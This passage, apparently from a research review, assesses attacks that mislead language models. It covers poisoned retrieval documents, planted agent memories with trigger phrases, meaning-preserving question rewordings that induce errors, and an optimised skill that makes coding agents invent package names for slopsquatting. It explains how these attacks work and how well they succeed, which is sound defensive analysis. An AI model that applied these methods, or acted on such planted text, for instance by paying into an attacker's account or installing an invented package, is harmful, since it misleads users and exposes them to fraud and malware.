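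These retries account for much of the success. With Gemini, the two texts worked on 42% of the Natural Questions with no added phrase, 50% with the standard phrases, and 88% once retries were added. On MS-MARCO, the standard phrases did worse than no phrase, at 22% against 40%, but retries raised the rate to 83%. PoisonedRAG is designed not to query the system it attacks, so the comparison partly reflects InceptionRAG's ability to practise on its target. On most combinations of model and question set, though, InceptionRAG needed only about two queries per success.

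Some of the added phrases also read like directions to the model about how to reason, which blurs the line between a planted falsehood and a planted instruction. InceptionRAG is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that false statements alone can mislead models. The 40% to 66% that the bare texts achieved with Gemini is a better measure of that effect.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning makes a model more vulnerable to this attack, because a weak model fails to connect the two texts. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, gave the target answer to only 46% of the Natural Questions. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is also old, reached 80%, and Grok 4 Fast, a much newer reasoning model, reached 84%. The models also differ in age, training and developer, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the differences. The explanation is plausible for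 very weak models, but there is little sign in these figures that more reasoning ability increases vulnerability beyond some basic level of competence.

### Systems that re-rank their results

Many commercial systems reorder the retriever's results before passing them to the model. They fetch a longer list, and a second model, called a re-ranker, reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the list. Because the re-ranker compares the actual wording of the question and the passage, while the retriever compares only their embeddings, it can detect when a passage is on the right subject but badly put together.

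Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added a re-ranker to the standard experiment. The retriever fetched 100 candidates and the re-ranker kept five. They trained the re-ranker on 1,000 ordinary examples, none of them attacks. They then planted five texts for each of 500 questions from each question set, a sample five times as large as most others. The results below are for Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B as the language model and a small re-ranker called MiniLM.

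| Attack | Success without re-ranker | Success with re-ranker |
|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Planted instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| False passage without the question | 37.0% | 27.6% |

The false passage without the question lost the least, probably because the other attacks in the table rely on a copy of the question in the planted text to make the retriever select it. Before re-ranking, Yang and colleagues append the question to every candidate, clean or planted, which cancels that advantage. They describe the protection as a free benefit of ordinary re-ranking, but appending the question is an additional step, and an operator who installs a re-ranker without it may not get the same protection.

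The researchers then designed attacks for systems with a re-ranker. In the black-box version, a language model writes a focused passage in the style of an encyclopedia. This succeeded 63.0% of the time on Natural Questions. The white-box version, which assumes the attacker has the re-ranker's parameters, changes about 1% of the passage's characters to improve its rank. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 72.2% of the time with five planted texts and 58.6% with one. On MS-MARCO, a single text succeeded only 31.6% of the time. The success rate on Natural Questions fell from 72.2% to 48.6% when the first search matched words instead of embeddings.

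The systems in this study were not very good even without an attack. With the re-ranker in place, Llama 3 8B answered 37.4% of the Natural Questions correctly, by a strict test that looked only at its first sentence. A system that is usually wrong or unhelpful may be easier to push toward a particular wrong answer. The six language models were small, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, resisted more than most. It gave the target answer to 67.2% of the Natural Questions under the white-box attack, compared with 88.6% for Vicuna-7B.

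### Newer models and what a model already knows

A language model draws on its training when it answers a question. If it has learned from thousands of documents that Canberra is the capital of Australia, one retrieved page that names Sydney might not change its answer.

A simple calculation shows when a model's prior knowledge should prevail over planted documents. Suppose a model starts out 95% sure of the true answer, which is odds of 19 to 1, and treats each document as four times as likely to name an answer if that answer is true. One false document cuts the odds to 19 ÷ 4, or about 4.8 to 1, so the model should still prefer the true answer. Three false documents cut them to 19 ÷ 64, or about 0.3 to 1, so it should prefer the false one. Language models don't literally calculate like this, but the example shows why several planted texts are so effective. The reasoning goes wrong when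 it multiplies by four for each document, because that is justified only if the documents are independent, and one attacker wrote all three.

The 2024 experiment gives a rough idea of what happens when the documents all agree. GPT-4 could probably have answered many of the Natural Questions without any documents. But when its context consisted almost entirely of planted texts, it gave the target answer 97% of the time, or 92% when Zou and colleagues checked the answers by hand.

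Part of the reason may be that operators of such systems instruct the model to rely on the documents. Jiao and colleagues, who developed GuardRAG, a filter for retrieved documents, instruct the model to answer from the information in the contexts and to reply "I don't know" if the answer isn't there. A model that follows this instruction will repeat a false document's claims when it has no other document. A high attack success rate can therefore reflect how well the model follows the operator's instructions as much as how readily it accepts false information.

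Models differ more when the context also contains correct documents. Jiao and colleagues reused the PoisonedRAG team's released texts and gave each model ten retrieved passages for each of 100 questions per set. With no defence and either three or five planted texts in the context, GPT-4o gave the target answer to between 22% and 40% of the questions, and Llama-2-13B to between 68% and 87%. GPT-4o, the newer and more capable model, resisted the same attack better. It may have relied on knowledge from training or weighed the ten passages more sensibly, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

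In one of their examples, a model does appear to answer from its own knowledge. It was asked which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages said Montgomery County, and four clean ones gave the correct answer, Lehigh County. The filter removed all nine, leaving only an apartment listing, and the model still answered Lehigh County. But by then nothing in the context contradicted that answer, so the example doesn't show that the model would have given it with the planted passages present.

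This study also includes GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from 2025, but only with the filter switched on. They gave the target answer to between 0% and 16% of the questions, depending on the attack and the question set. Since the filter removed 87% to 100% of the planted documents, these low rates are mainly evidence about the filter. The most informative case is the white-box PoisonedRAG attack on MS-MARCO, where the filter did worst and let through 13% of the planted documents. GPT-5 gave the target answer to 10% of those questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 to 16% and the two Llama-2 models to 20%. This suggests that GPT-5 is not immune to planted text, though the differences between the models are small for samples of 100 questions.

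Even the 10% may be too high, because the study counted an attack as successful whenever the response contained the target answer. Under an attack called POISONCRAFT on Natural Questions, GPT-5's responses contained the correct answer 99% of the time and the target answer 13% of the time. These add up to 112%, so at least 12% of the responses contained both. A response such as "one source gives Montgomery County, but it is Lehigh County" would count as a success for the attacker, even though it gives the reader the correct answer. Newer models that discuss conflicts between their sources will produce such responses more often than older ones that give only an answer, so this method could increasingly exaggerate how often attacks work.

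The 2025 benchmark of 13 attacks also concludes that the latest models it tested remain highly vulnerable to planted context. A better test of a model's own knowledge would be to ask it each question without documents, then compare the attack's success rate on the questions it answered correctly with the rate on the rest. The 70% accuracy that Zou and colleagues report for PaLM 2 on Natural Questions without an attack can't be used for this, because PaLM 2 was given retrieved documents.

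### Planted memories

An agent's persistent memory is in effect a small document collection that the agent writes for itself. Suppose an assistant reads a web page that falsely says one of the user's suppliers has changed its bank account, and saves the claim as a note, perhaps without recording where it came from. For weeks the user asks about other things, and the note stays in storage because it matches none of them. Then the user asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The note matches this request, so it is added to the context, along with the attacker's account number.

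A planted claim works only if the agent saves it to memory, recalls it during the right task and then acts on it. A researcher who writes the claim straight into memory skips the first step, so they measure a higher success rate than a real attacker would get.

Getting a planted memory retrieved is harder than getting a planted document retrieved, because the attacker may not know what the user will ask for later. AgentPoison (Zhaorun Chen and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by using a trigger phrase. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, that the attacker tunes the planted entries so that requests containing the trigger retrieve them. Other requests work normally, so a user who tests the agent without the trigger will find nothing wrong. The trigger still has to appear in a request, however. A rare phrase gives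 the attacker precise control but may never appear unless someone inserts it, while a common one, such as a company's name, appears without the attacker's help but makes the attack easier to notice.

Accounts differ on how much access AgentPoison needs. Tran and colleagues class it with attacks that assume full access to both the retriever and the language model. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues lists it as needing access to the retriever and the contents of the collection, but not to the model. Either way, it needs more access than PoisonedRAG or CorruptRAG, and few outsiders would have that access unless the product used a publicly available retriever.

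The benchmark tested AgentPoison on document collections, where the attack aimed to make the system refuse to answer. It succeeded on 99% of questions from Natural Questions and on every question from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. When the collection contained more correct texts, its success rate fell to 5% on Natural Questions and 1% on HotpotQA. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the system never refused, even though the retriever selected the planted texts every time.

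These figures don't transfer directly to an agent's memory, where the results would probably be worse for the defender. The expanded collections protected the system because they held many correct texts on each subject. An agent may have only one note about a supplier, and if that note is false, nothing else in memory contradicts it. The agent may also save conclusions drawn from the false note. Tran and colleagues describe a related attack on document collections, called BRRA, in which the attacker repeatedly feeds a model's biased answers back into the collection so that the bias builds up. An agent that stores its own conclusions could do something similar without further help from the attacker.

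### What the experiments assume

In all of these studies, the researchers added the planted texts to their own copy of a collection and assumed that a real attacker could also get texts into the collection. Zou and colleagues support this assumption with an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. But for their Wikipedia test, they added the texts to a copy from December 2018. On the live site, a false edit would have to survive until the system next copied the page.

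The experiments also assume that the attacker knows the question. The exact wording matters fairly little. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions after planting the texts, success on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%. Both of InceptionRAG's texts appeared in the results for almost every rephrased question. It is a stronger assumption that the attacker knows which subject users will ask about, and the success rates don't account for it because the researchers ask only the questions they have prepared for. If an attacker plants texts for 100 questions and users ask ten of them, a 90% success rate means nine wrong answers.

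Most of the studies use 100 questions per set, so small differences between their results may be due to chance. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 10 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 points for the 500 questions that Yang and colleagues used. The 97% in the original experiment is compatible with a true rate from about 91% to 99%. The gap between CorruptRAG and PoisonedRAG is too large and consistent to be chance, but the gap between two rival attacks that scored 69% and 62% on Natural Questions could easily be.

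Each question in these experiments has a short, definite answer that a program can check for. People also ask assistants to compare products, summarise a dispute or recommend a course of action. A planted text could shift the emphasis of those answers without producing any phrase that a program could search for. The experiments provide little evidence about attacks of that sort.

The other difficulty is that the models in the 2024 experiment were old by 2026, and several later studies kept using GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 to make their results comparable with earlier ones. The drop in success rate from Llama-2-13B to GPT-4o on identical planted texts shows how much the choice of model can matter. Rates above 90% on the older models are good evidence that the mechanism works, but they are a poor estimate of how often it would work on a current product.

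## Laboratory experiments that induce hallucination through wording

The experiments with planted documents gave the model false statements to repeat, but a model can also go wrong when its context contains none. Two differently worded questions with the same meaning are different sequences of tokens, so a model can give different probabilities to the words that follow. An attacker can exploit this by changing the question or the standing instructions that accompany it.

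### The same question in other words

In *SECA* (Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks), Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for rewordings that keep a question's meaning but make a model answer it wrongly. In their example, a model correctly solves 24 = 2p when asked for the value of p, but picks 8 from four options when asked what p is if doubling it gives 24. Its explanation starts by dividing 24 by 2, then uses false arithmetic to reach 8.

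They state the search as an optimisation problem with two constraints:

maximise log P(y* | x), subject to SE(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ X

Here x₀ is the original question, x is the reworded one, and y* is the letter of a wrong answer. P(y* | x) is the probability the model assigns to that letter when given x. SE equals 1 if the two questions are equivalent and 0 otherwise, and X is the set of coherent questions. Without the constraints, an attacker could tell the model to answer falsely, or change 2p to 3p, and the resulting "error" would only show that the model had answered a different question.

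In the search, one language model proposes rewordings, and a program keeps those that make the wrong letter more likely. A stronger model then checks that the original and reworded questions imply each other, and that the rewording preserves the meaning and the correct answer without adding or leaving out anything essential. The best three candidates go into the next round, and the search runs for up to 30 rounds. The method needs the target model's output probabilities but not its parameters.

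The researchers used 347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, all of which their seven main target models normally answered correctly. They counted an attack as successful if the model chose a wrong option and then gave an explanation that GPT-4.1 judged to be false or to misrepresent the question. For their main figure, they allowed 30 tries per question and required only one success.

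On a subset of 218 questions, rewording raised the success rate from 64% to 81% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 10% to 37% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's 64% came from the original wording of questions it normally gets right, so 30 tries are enough to produce many errors without an attack.

The number of tries also accounts for most of the difference between models. With each of the 16 exam subjects weighted equally, rewording succeeded within 30 tries on 83% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 35% for GPT-4.1-Nano. With only one try, the two models were about equally easy to mislead, at 29% and 25%. GPT-4.1-Nano apparently tends to repeat its answer, right or wrong, while Llama's answers vary.

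Liang and colleagues report almost no changes of meaning, but they measure this with the same checker that approved the questions during the search. Two people who reviewed a sample of its judgements agreed with only 77% and 68% of its approvals. In one series of candidates, a question about the wild progenitor of maize gradually turns into one about a "historical plant" that is the ancestor of modern maize, losing the requirement that the plant be wild. Some of the reported successes therefore probably involve questions whose meaning had changed, so the success rates are likely somewhat too high.

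### Questions about a supplied text

Many systems answer from documents, so a more practical test is whether rewording makes a model depart from a text it was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) calls output that contradicts the supplied text an intrinsic hallucination, and output that conflicts with training data or reality an extrinsic one. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, August 2026) adapts SECA and four other search methods to induce intrinsic hallucinations. It also counts claims that the text doesn't support as intrinsic.

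They keep the supplied text fixed and change only the question. In a real RAG system, a reworded question might also retrieve different documents, and this design removes that complication. The attacker looks for

q* = argmax E[H(q′, c, y)], over all q′ equivalent to q

where q is the original question, q′ a rewording, c the supplied text and y the model's answer. H is a score for how unfaithful the answer is to the text, and E is the average over the answers the model might give. Two questions count as equivalent if each implies the other.

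The researchers tested five small open models and five commercial ones on three question sets. FailSafeQA covers company financial filings, ANAH-v2 covers general topics, and FaithEval supplies passages that are deliberately false. With the original wording, the commercial models answered 94% to 100% of the questions in the first two sets faithfully, and 72% to 92% of those in FaithEval. The table gives the share of these faithful answers that became unfaithful under a version of SECA that sees only the model's output.

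| Model | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 14% | 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 25% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25% | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16% | 10% | 57% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51% | 40% | 57% |

The FaithEval results are the most dramatic, but they are hard to interpret as a security risk. The passages are false, so a model has to repeat a falsehood to count as faithful, and it counts as hallucinating if it gives the true answer. One passage claims that a facial tumour disease in Tasmanian devils is not infectious. After a rewording, MiniMax-M2.1 ignored the passage and correctly called the disease a contagious cancer. The study counts this as a successful attack, although an operator worried about planted documents would want the model to answer this way.

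Many of the other successes did not involve invention either. When Sharma and colleagues classified the failures that this attack caused in commercial models, 23% involved a refusal or hedging, 29% faulty reasoning and 11% unsupported or fabricated content. A failure could fall into more than one category. For the open models, they used a version of SECA that explicitly searched for rewordings likely to produce "Unable to answer", and 56% of its successes were refusals or hedges. Refusing a question that the text answers is a fault, but users can notice it more easily than an omission. For example, GPT-5-nano listed five subsidiaries of a bank holding company, then left some of them out when the request was worded slightly differently.

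These results depend heavily on the equivalence check. The researchers also tried GCG, an attack that swaps individual words, on two small models. With a loose similarity filter during the search, GCG appeared to succeed on every FaithEval question it was scored on. After the strict equivalence check, the success rates were 7% and 15%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made the final judgements of equivalence and faithfulness. On 150 examples, its agreement with two human reviewers about equivalence was 0.68 and 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers' agreement with each other was slightly lower, at 0.63. Whether two questions mean the same thing is partly a matter of opinion, which limits the precision of these success rates.

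### False details in the question

Both studies exclude the simpler method of putting something false in the question. Suppose a doctor gives a model a case description with an abnormal result from a blood test that doesn't exist. The model might ignore the result, say it doesn't recognise the test, or explain what the result means for the patient. Only the last is a hallucination, but the wording of the request encourages it, because medical writers usually interpret a test result and rarely question whether the test exists. Cossio lists an "overly confirmatory tendency" among the causes of hallucination that lie in the prompt.

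A false premise doesn't always make a model hallucinate. The original question about Tasmanian devils stated that parasites cause the disease, which the passage contradicted. MiniMax-M2.1 rejected the claim and answered from the passage. The reworded question put the claim in an "if" clause and asked for a "modern" classification of the organism responsible, and the model stopped relying on the passage. But the reworded question arguably asks for something different, so this case can't show that changing the premise caused the shift.

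Inserting false details gives an attacker more control over a model's errors than rewording a question does. Rewording makes an error more likely, but the attacker has little control over what the error will be. If the attacker inserts an invented blood test, any resulting error will concern that test. The attacker needs a way to get the false detail into the model's input, for instance through a form or case file that another person will submit.

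A developer can add a warning telling the model to check a question's assumptions before answering. Researchers would have to test the warning on real but unfamiliar details as well as fabricated ones to find out whether it helps, because a model that treated every unfamiliar detail as suspect would do very well on the fabricated cases but be useless to a specialist.

### A skill that encourages invention

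An attacker who can only reword their own questions mostly misleads themselves, but a skill can reach other people because it stays in the agent's context while they ask ordinary questions. In *Harmless Yet Harmful*, Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a skill could make coding agents recommend more Python packages that don't exist, which would give slopsquatters more opportunities. They call this the Neutral Prompting Attack because the skill is supposed to contain only innocent advice, such as to be imaginative and thorough, and doesn't name a package.

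The researchers began with an ordinary Python programming skill from a public marketplace. A program repeatedly had a language model rewrite parts of the skill, add sections or change its introduction. The program scored each version mainly by how many nonexistent packages a model recommended when using it, and kept the best. The researchers used 5% of the coding requests for this search and the other 95% for the evaluation. They also made a "stealth" version by having a model rewrite the original skill to encourage creativity while still reading naturally.

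The table shows the share of responses that contained at least one invented package, for requests that a language model had written about long-popular packages.

| Model | Ordinary skill | Optimised skill | Stealth skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 5.21% | 12.32% | 5.91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 3.53% | 57.76% | 8.26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.85% | 27.27% | 10.62% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 37.22% | 51.42% | 38.88% |

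The optimised skill had a very large effect on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a more modest one on the others. On recent questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, it barely affected the smaller Qwen model, whose rate rose from 14.77% to 15.32%. Hsu and colleagues report one optimisation run for each setting, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between runs.

The stealth skill had a much smaller effect. It more than doubled the larger Qwen model's rate, but only to 8.26%, and added less than two percentage points for each of the other three models. The stealth skill is the better test of the paper's main claim, that harmless-looking advice can cause the problem, because the optimised skills are not very neutral. The sample in the paper instructs the agent to prefer experimental packages and has a heading about forcing the hallucination of fake ones. Even the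 stealth sample openly states that its objective is to increase the use of nonexistent packages, which it describes as research. None of the six scanner set-ups that the researchers tried flagged the stealth skill as malicious, which is troubling given its stated objective.

A comparison of different kinds of advice supports the same conclusion. With the larger Qwen model, optimised text that encouraged only creativity raised the rate to 44.60%, while text that encouraged only completeness left it almost unchanged at 3.57%. With the gentler stealth method, no single kind of advice raised the rate above 3.91%. Ordinary encouragement to be creative or thorough therefore seems to do little by itself, at least for this model, and the large increases came from much more heavily optimised text.

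#### How the install rate is counted

Hsu and colleagues also report how often the agent's installation commands included an invented package. An invented package matters more in a command than in the text, because a user may copy the command or an agent may run it. They define this install rate as a percentage of all the responses they evaluated, but their numbers don't fit that definition. With the stealth skill, Gemma 3 invented a package in 10.62% of responses, yet its install rate was 63.93%. Any response whose install command names an invented package also contains an invented package, so the install rate could not be the higher of the two if both covered the same responses.

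The most likely explanation is that the install rate covers only responses that contain an install command. If 100 of 1,000 responses contained such a command and 64 of those commands named an invented package, the install rate would be 64%, but only 6.4% of all responses would include a command to install an invented package. The paper doesn't give the number of responses with install commands, so a reader can't convert its install rates into a risk per request. A skill could also change how often a model gives an install command, which would make the rates before and after the attack hard to compare.

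#### From one model to another

An attacker may not know which model a user's agent runs on, so the researchers also tried the skill they had optimised on the larger Qwen model with five other models. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of invented packages with the ordinary skill, at 1.28%, but the optimised skill raised it to 29.29%, the largest increase. Llama 3.1 8B's rate hardly changed, from 16.43% to 17.74%. A skill optimised on Gemma 3 also transferred poorly to the smaller Qwen model, which invented packages in 6.71% of responses, compared with 5.21% with the ordinary skill.

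GPT-5's result suggests that a more capable model isn't necessarily safer against this kind of attack. It may simply have followed the instructions better. A model that follows a demand for experimental packages will look beyond the packages it knows well, where it is more likely to invent one. Similarly, a model that follows an instruction to rely on its sources will repeat a false claim from a planted document. However, one optimised skill and one set of requests aren't enough to establish that this explains GPT-5's result.

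### Raising the error rate and directing the error

A high rate of invented packages is useful to a slopsquatter only if some of the names are predictable. The attacker has to register a name before a model gives it to a victim. As a rough guide, the chance that a request produces a name the attacker has registered is

h × c

where h is the chance that the response contains an invented name, and c is the chance that such a name is one of those the attacker registered. This treats each affected response as containing one invented name. Suppose the attacker's names make up 2% of inventions. With the larger Qwen model and the ordinary skill, h is 3.53%, so about 0.07% of requests would produce a registered name. With the optimised skill, h is 57.76% and the figure rises to about 1.2%. The skill makes the attack 16 times as productive without steering the model toward any particular name. But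 if the model invented a new name every time, c would be close to zero and the extra errors would be worthless to the attacker.

Hsu and colleagues found that 73.7% of invented names were unique with the ordinary skill and 54.4% with the optimised one. They conclude that the attack makes certain names recur, instead of just adding random noise. Repeated names help an attacker, who could run the skill on the same model, record the most common invented names and register them.

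The comparison doesn't prove that the skill made the names more predictable, though, because repetition also increases with the number of inventions. If a model picked invented names at random from a fixed list of 1,000, about 98% of them would be different after 50 inventions but only about 69% after 800, even though it chose them the same way. The optimised skill produced many more inventions than the ordinary one, so some of the fall from 73.7% to 54.4% would have happened anyway. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of invented names from each condition, or measure what share of them the ten most common names make up.

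An attacker can also steer the model toward a specific error. Hsu and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier attack called Dependency Steering, in which a malicious skill pushes an agent toward a package the attacker has chosen. The attacker needs to register only one name, but the skill has to favour that package somehow, which gives a reviewer something to find. A skill that only raises the error rate leaves less evidence, but the attacker has less control over which package the agent names.

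SECA lies somewhere between the two. Its search pushes the model toward a particular wrong option, but the researchers pick the wrong option the model is already most likely to choose, and they count any wrong option as a success. The results therefore don't show that an attacker could get a false answer of their choice. Errors in the faithfulness study are even less directed. A rewording that makes a model refuse to answer a question about a financial filing might help someone who wants to make the system unreliable, but not someone who wants it to report a particular false profit figure.

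### Multiple-choice questions and small models

The format of the SECA test makes errors more likely than they would be in normal use. Its prompt ends by asking for the letter of the correct option, so the model has to answer before it does any working. In the example with 24 = 2p, the false arithmetic comes after the choice of 8 and serves to justify it. A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, might find 12 first. Liang and colleagues didn't test reasoning models. They note that their objective would need to change, because the position of the answer is hard to predict after a chain of reasoning of unknown length.

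Multiple-choice questions also make attackers seem to have more control over the wrong answer than they do. With three wrong options, a model that errs at random will choose the one the attacker wanted in a third of its errors. An open question doesn't limit the model to a few wrong answers, so the same weakness might produce a different mistake with each attempt.

The range of models tested is a further limitation. Most of the open models have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and the commercial ones are mainly small, cheap versions such as GPT-4.1-Nano and GPT-5-nano. Sharma and colleagues found no general relation between a model's size and its vulnerability to rewording, so it is unsafe to assume larger models are immune. They leave open whether large reasoning models fail in the same way. The best evidence about a leading model is the GPT-5 result, which covers one skill and a model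 from 2025.

Even that result comes from the text of GPT-5's responses, and the researchers themselves checked the package names against the Python registry afterwards. The result therefore doesn't show how often a coding agent that looks up packages would recommend an invented one.

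## Measurements of the names that models invent

Slopsquatting exploits mistakes that models make when they answer ordinary requests. To measure these mistakes, researchers send models thousands of requests, extract the names in the answers and check which ones don't exist. They have done this for software packages, code repositories, skills and web domains. The main reported result is usually an average error rate, but an attacker also needs to know which invented names will come up again.

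### Package names in 2024

Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote. Python programmers download them from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. Anyone can publish on either registry, and installing a package can run its code immediately. An install command with an invented name fails harmlessly until someone registers that name.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security in 2025) tested 16 models and became the baseline for later work. About half of the requests came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 pieces of code. For each one, the researchers collected the package names in any install commands, then asked the model that had written the code which packages it needed and which the original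 task called for.

Of the 2.23 million packages that the models recommended, 440,445 (19.7%) didn't exist, and these had 205,474 distinct names. The overall rate mostly reflects the open models, which made up 13 of the 16 and averaged 21.7%. OpenAI's three models averaged 5.2%, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. On Python requests, every model had a higher rate for questions and packages that had become popular in the previous year.

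Few of the invented Python names looked like typing errors. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name, and nearly half differed from every real name by six characters or more. Defences against typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular names, would therefore miss most of them. Of the invented names, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that a model had recommended for Python.

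### Why repetition matters more than the average rate

An invented package name is worth registering to an attacker only if the model repeats it. If a model invents a package in 20% of its responses but never repeats a name, an attacker gains nothing by registering the names it has already produced. If another model invents a package in only 2% of its responses but gives the same name in half of those, an attacker who registers that one name has a package matching 1% of all the model's responses.

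Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and ran each request ten more times to see how often the name recurred. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can therefore discard most one-off names by repeating each request a few times.

This sample favours persistent names, because a name that a model gives every time always turns up in the initial search, while one it gives once in twenty tries usually doesn't. But an attacker who collects names the same way benefits from the same bias. The researchers also limited the model to its more probable words, which slightly raised the rate of invention. Many invented names therefore seem to be answers the model is likely to give, rather than the result of improbable random choices.

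If a model repeats an invented name when given an identical request, that doesn't show that the name will appear when other people ask in their own words. Each distinct name in the study appeared only about 2.1 times on average, and a single piece of code could account for both appearances, since the researchers asked about it twice. Most of the 205,474 names would probably be useless to an attacker.

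An attacker also may not know which model a victim uses, so names that several models invent are more useful. Such names were uncommon in 2024, when 81% of invented names each came from only one model. Even models from the same family, which presumably had similar training data, mostly invented different names.

### Package names in 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) sent the same requests to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov published the first results in May and replaced them in November, after checking the names against the live registries.

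In the corrected results, the share of package mentions that referred to a nonexistent package ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). The share of responses that contained at least one invented package ranged from 2.15% to 3.39%. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate by the first measure and the lowest by the second, because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of requests.

The May version gave a range of 4.62% to 6.10%. The largest correction was for Python packages whose import names differ from their install names. Programmers install opencv-python, for example, but import it as cv2. The earlier count wrongly included many such import names as invented packages. Churilov also excluded packages that someone had published shortly before the models named them, and strings that no registry would accept as a name.

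The best of the 2026 models did no better than GPT-4 Turbo had two years earlier, though the gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least for the one open model tested. The comparison between years is rough because Churilov read names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models to list packages. The requests had also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. None of the five models could look anything up, and two were small and cheap, so these rates don't describe a leading coding agent with access to a package registry.

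#### Names that all five models invented

The five models invented 2,282 distinct names. All five invented 104 of these, under 5%, but Churilov's counts imply that those 104 account for 42% of the mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). On average, about 2.7% of responses contained an invented name, so if an attacker could register all 104, roughly 1.1% of responses to similar requests would contain a name the attacker controls.

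An outsider can register only some of these names. In April, Churilov disclosed the longer, uncorrected list to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a software security company. PyPI's rules and its list of prohibited names left 41 of the Python names open to registration, and Socket found 12 names open on npm. The 12 npm names are also on the corrected list. PyPI didn't say which 41 names were open, so Churilov couldn't work out how many of them are on the corrected list.

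On average, two models shared 22% of the names that either of them invented. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials and forum posts, or extended the same naming conventions too far. Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ from a registered package's name by a single character.

#### Which names people registered

Churilov's list of shared names became public by mistake on 30 April 2026, the day after the disclosure, which made it possible to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. By early November, someone had registered one of the 104 shared names and 24 of the other 2,178, about 1% of each group. In the main comparison, with similar names that four of the five models had invented, the data ruled out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but the groups were too small to rule out a smaller one.

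These registrations weren't necessarily attacks. The one shared name led to an empty package. Of the other 24, one had carried malware that npm removed, one was an openly declared reservation, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the remaining 22. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, and an ordinary developer might choose the same one. But the models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had found and removed malware.

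People install packages with names that models invented. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes a harmless test package with such a name that was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

### Routine and baiting requests to a local model

Developers who run models on their own computers often use smaller ones, which may invent more names. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) wrote 300 Python requests and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Some requests were routine, such as data processing or a basic script. Others were meant to bait the model into inventing a name, either by mentioning a package that doesn't exist or by pressing for something like the newest and most capable library for a task.

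The model failed on 0% to 10% of the routine requests, depending on the type, and on 40% to 73% of the baiting ones. A failure meant that an automatic detector still flagged a package name after the model's second attempt. The wording of a request can therefore matter far more than the differences between the 2026 models, and a single average rate does not show this. But naming a fictitious package outright was not reliable bait, since the model recommended that exact package in only one of ten such requests.

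When Llama 3.1 8B failed, the system passed the request to Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from the same family. The larger model failed on 71 of 85 such requests (84%), often by giving the same invented names. Raj and Sahu recommend a backup from a different developer, though they didn't test one. The overlap among Churilov's five models suggests that this would help but not remove every shared error.

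The failure rates also depend on how the detector classifies names. Half of the 179 names it flagged were already on PyPI, and it flagged those because their listings looked suspicious. Raj and Sahu didn't inspect these packages, so some may be small but legitimate projects.

### Checking and restricting package names

The simplest remedy is to check that each name exists in the registry before installing it, but this stops working once an attacker registers the name. This check would have passed half of the names that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged, because those packages already existed.

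A second check can use the registry's information about the package. Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten features, but a simpler rule worked as well on their data. It treats a package as suspicious if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a link to GitHub. Some new legitimate packages would fail that test, and an attacker could pass it by filling in the listing. Raj and Sahu didn't test the rule against an attacker who did so.

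Spracklen and colleagues tried to stop models from inventing package names. Supplying DeepSeek Coder 6.7B with relevant real packages lowered its rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 12.2%, and having it check its own answers lowered the rate to 13.0%. Further training on answers without invented packages lowered it to 2.7%, but the share of programming problems the model solved fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

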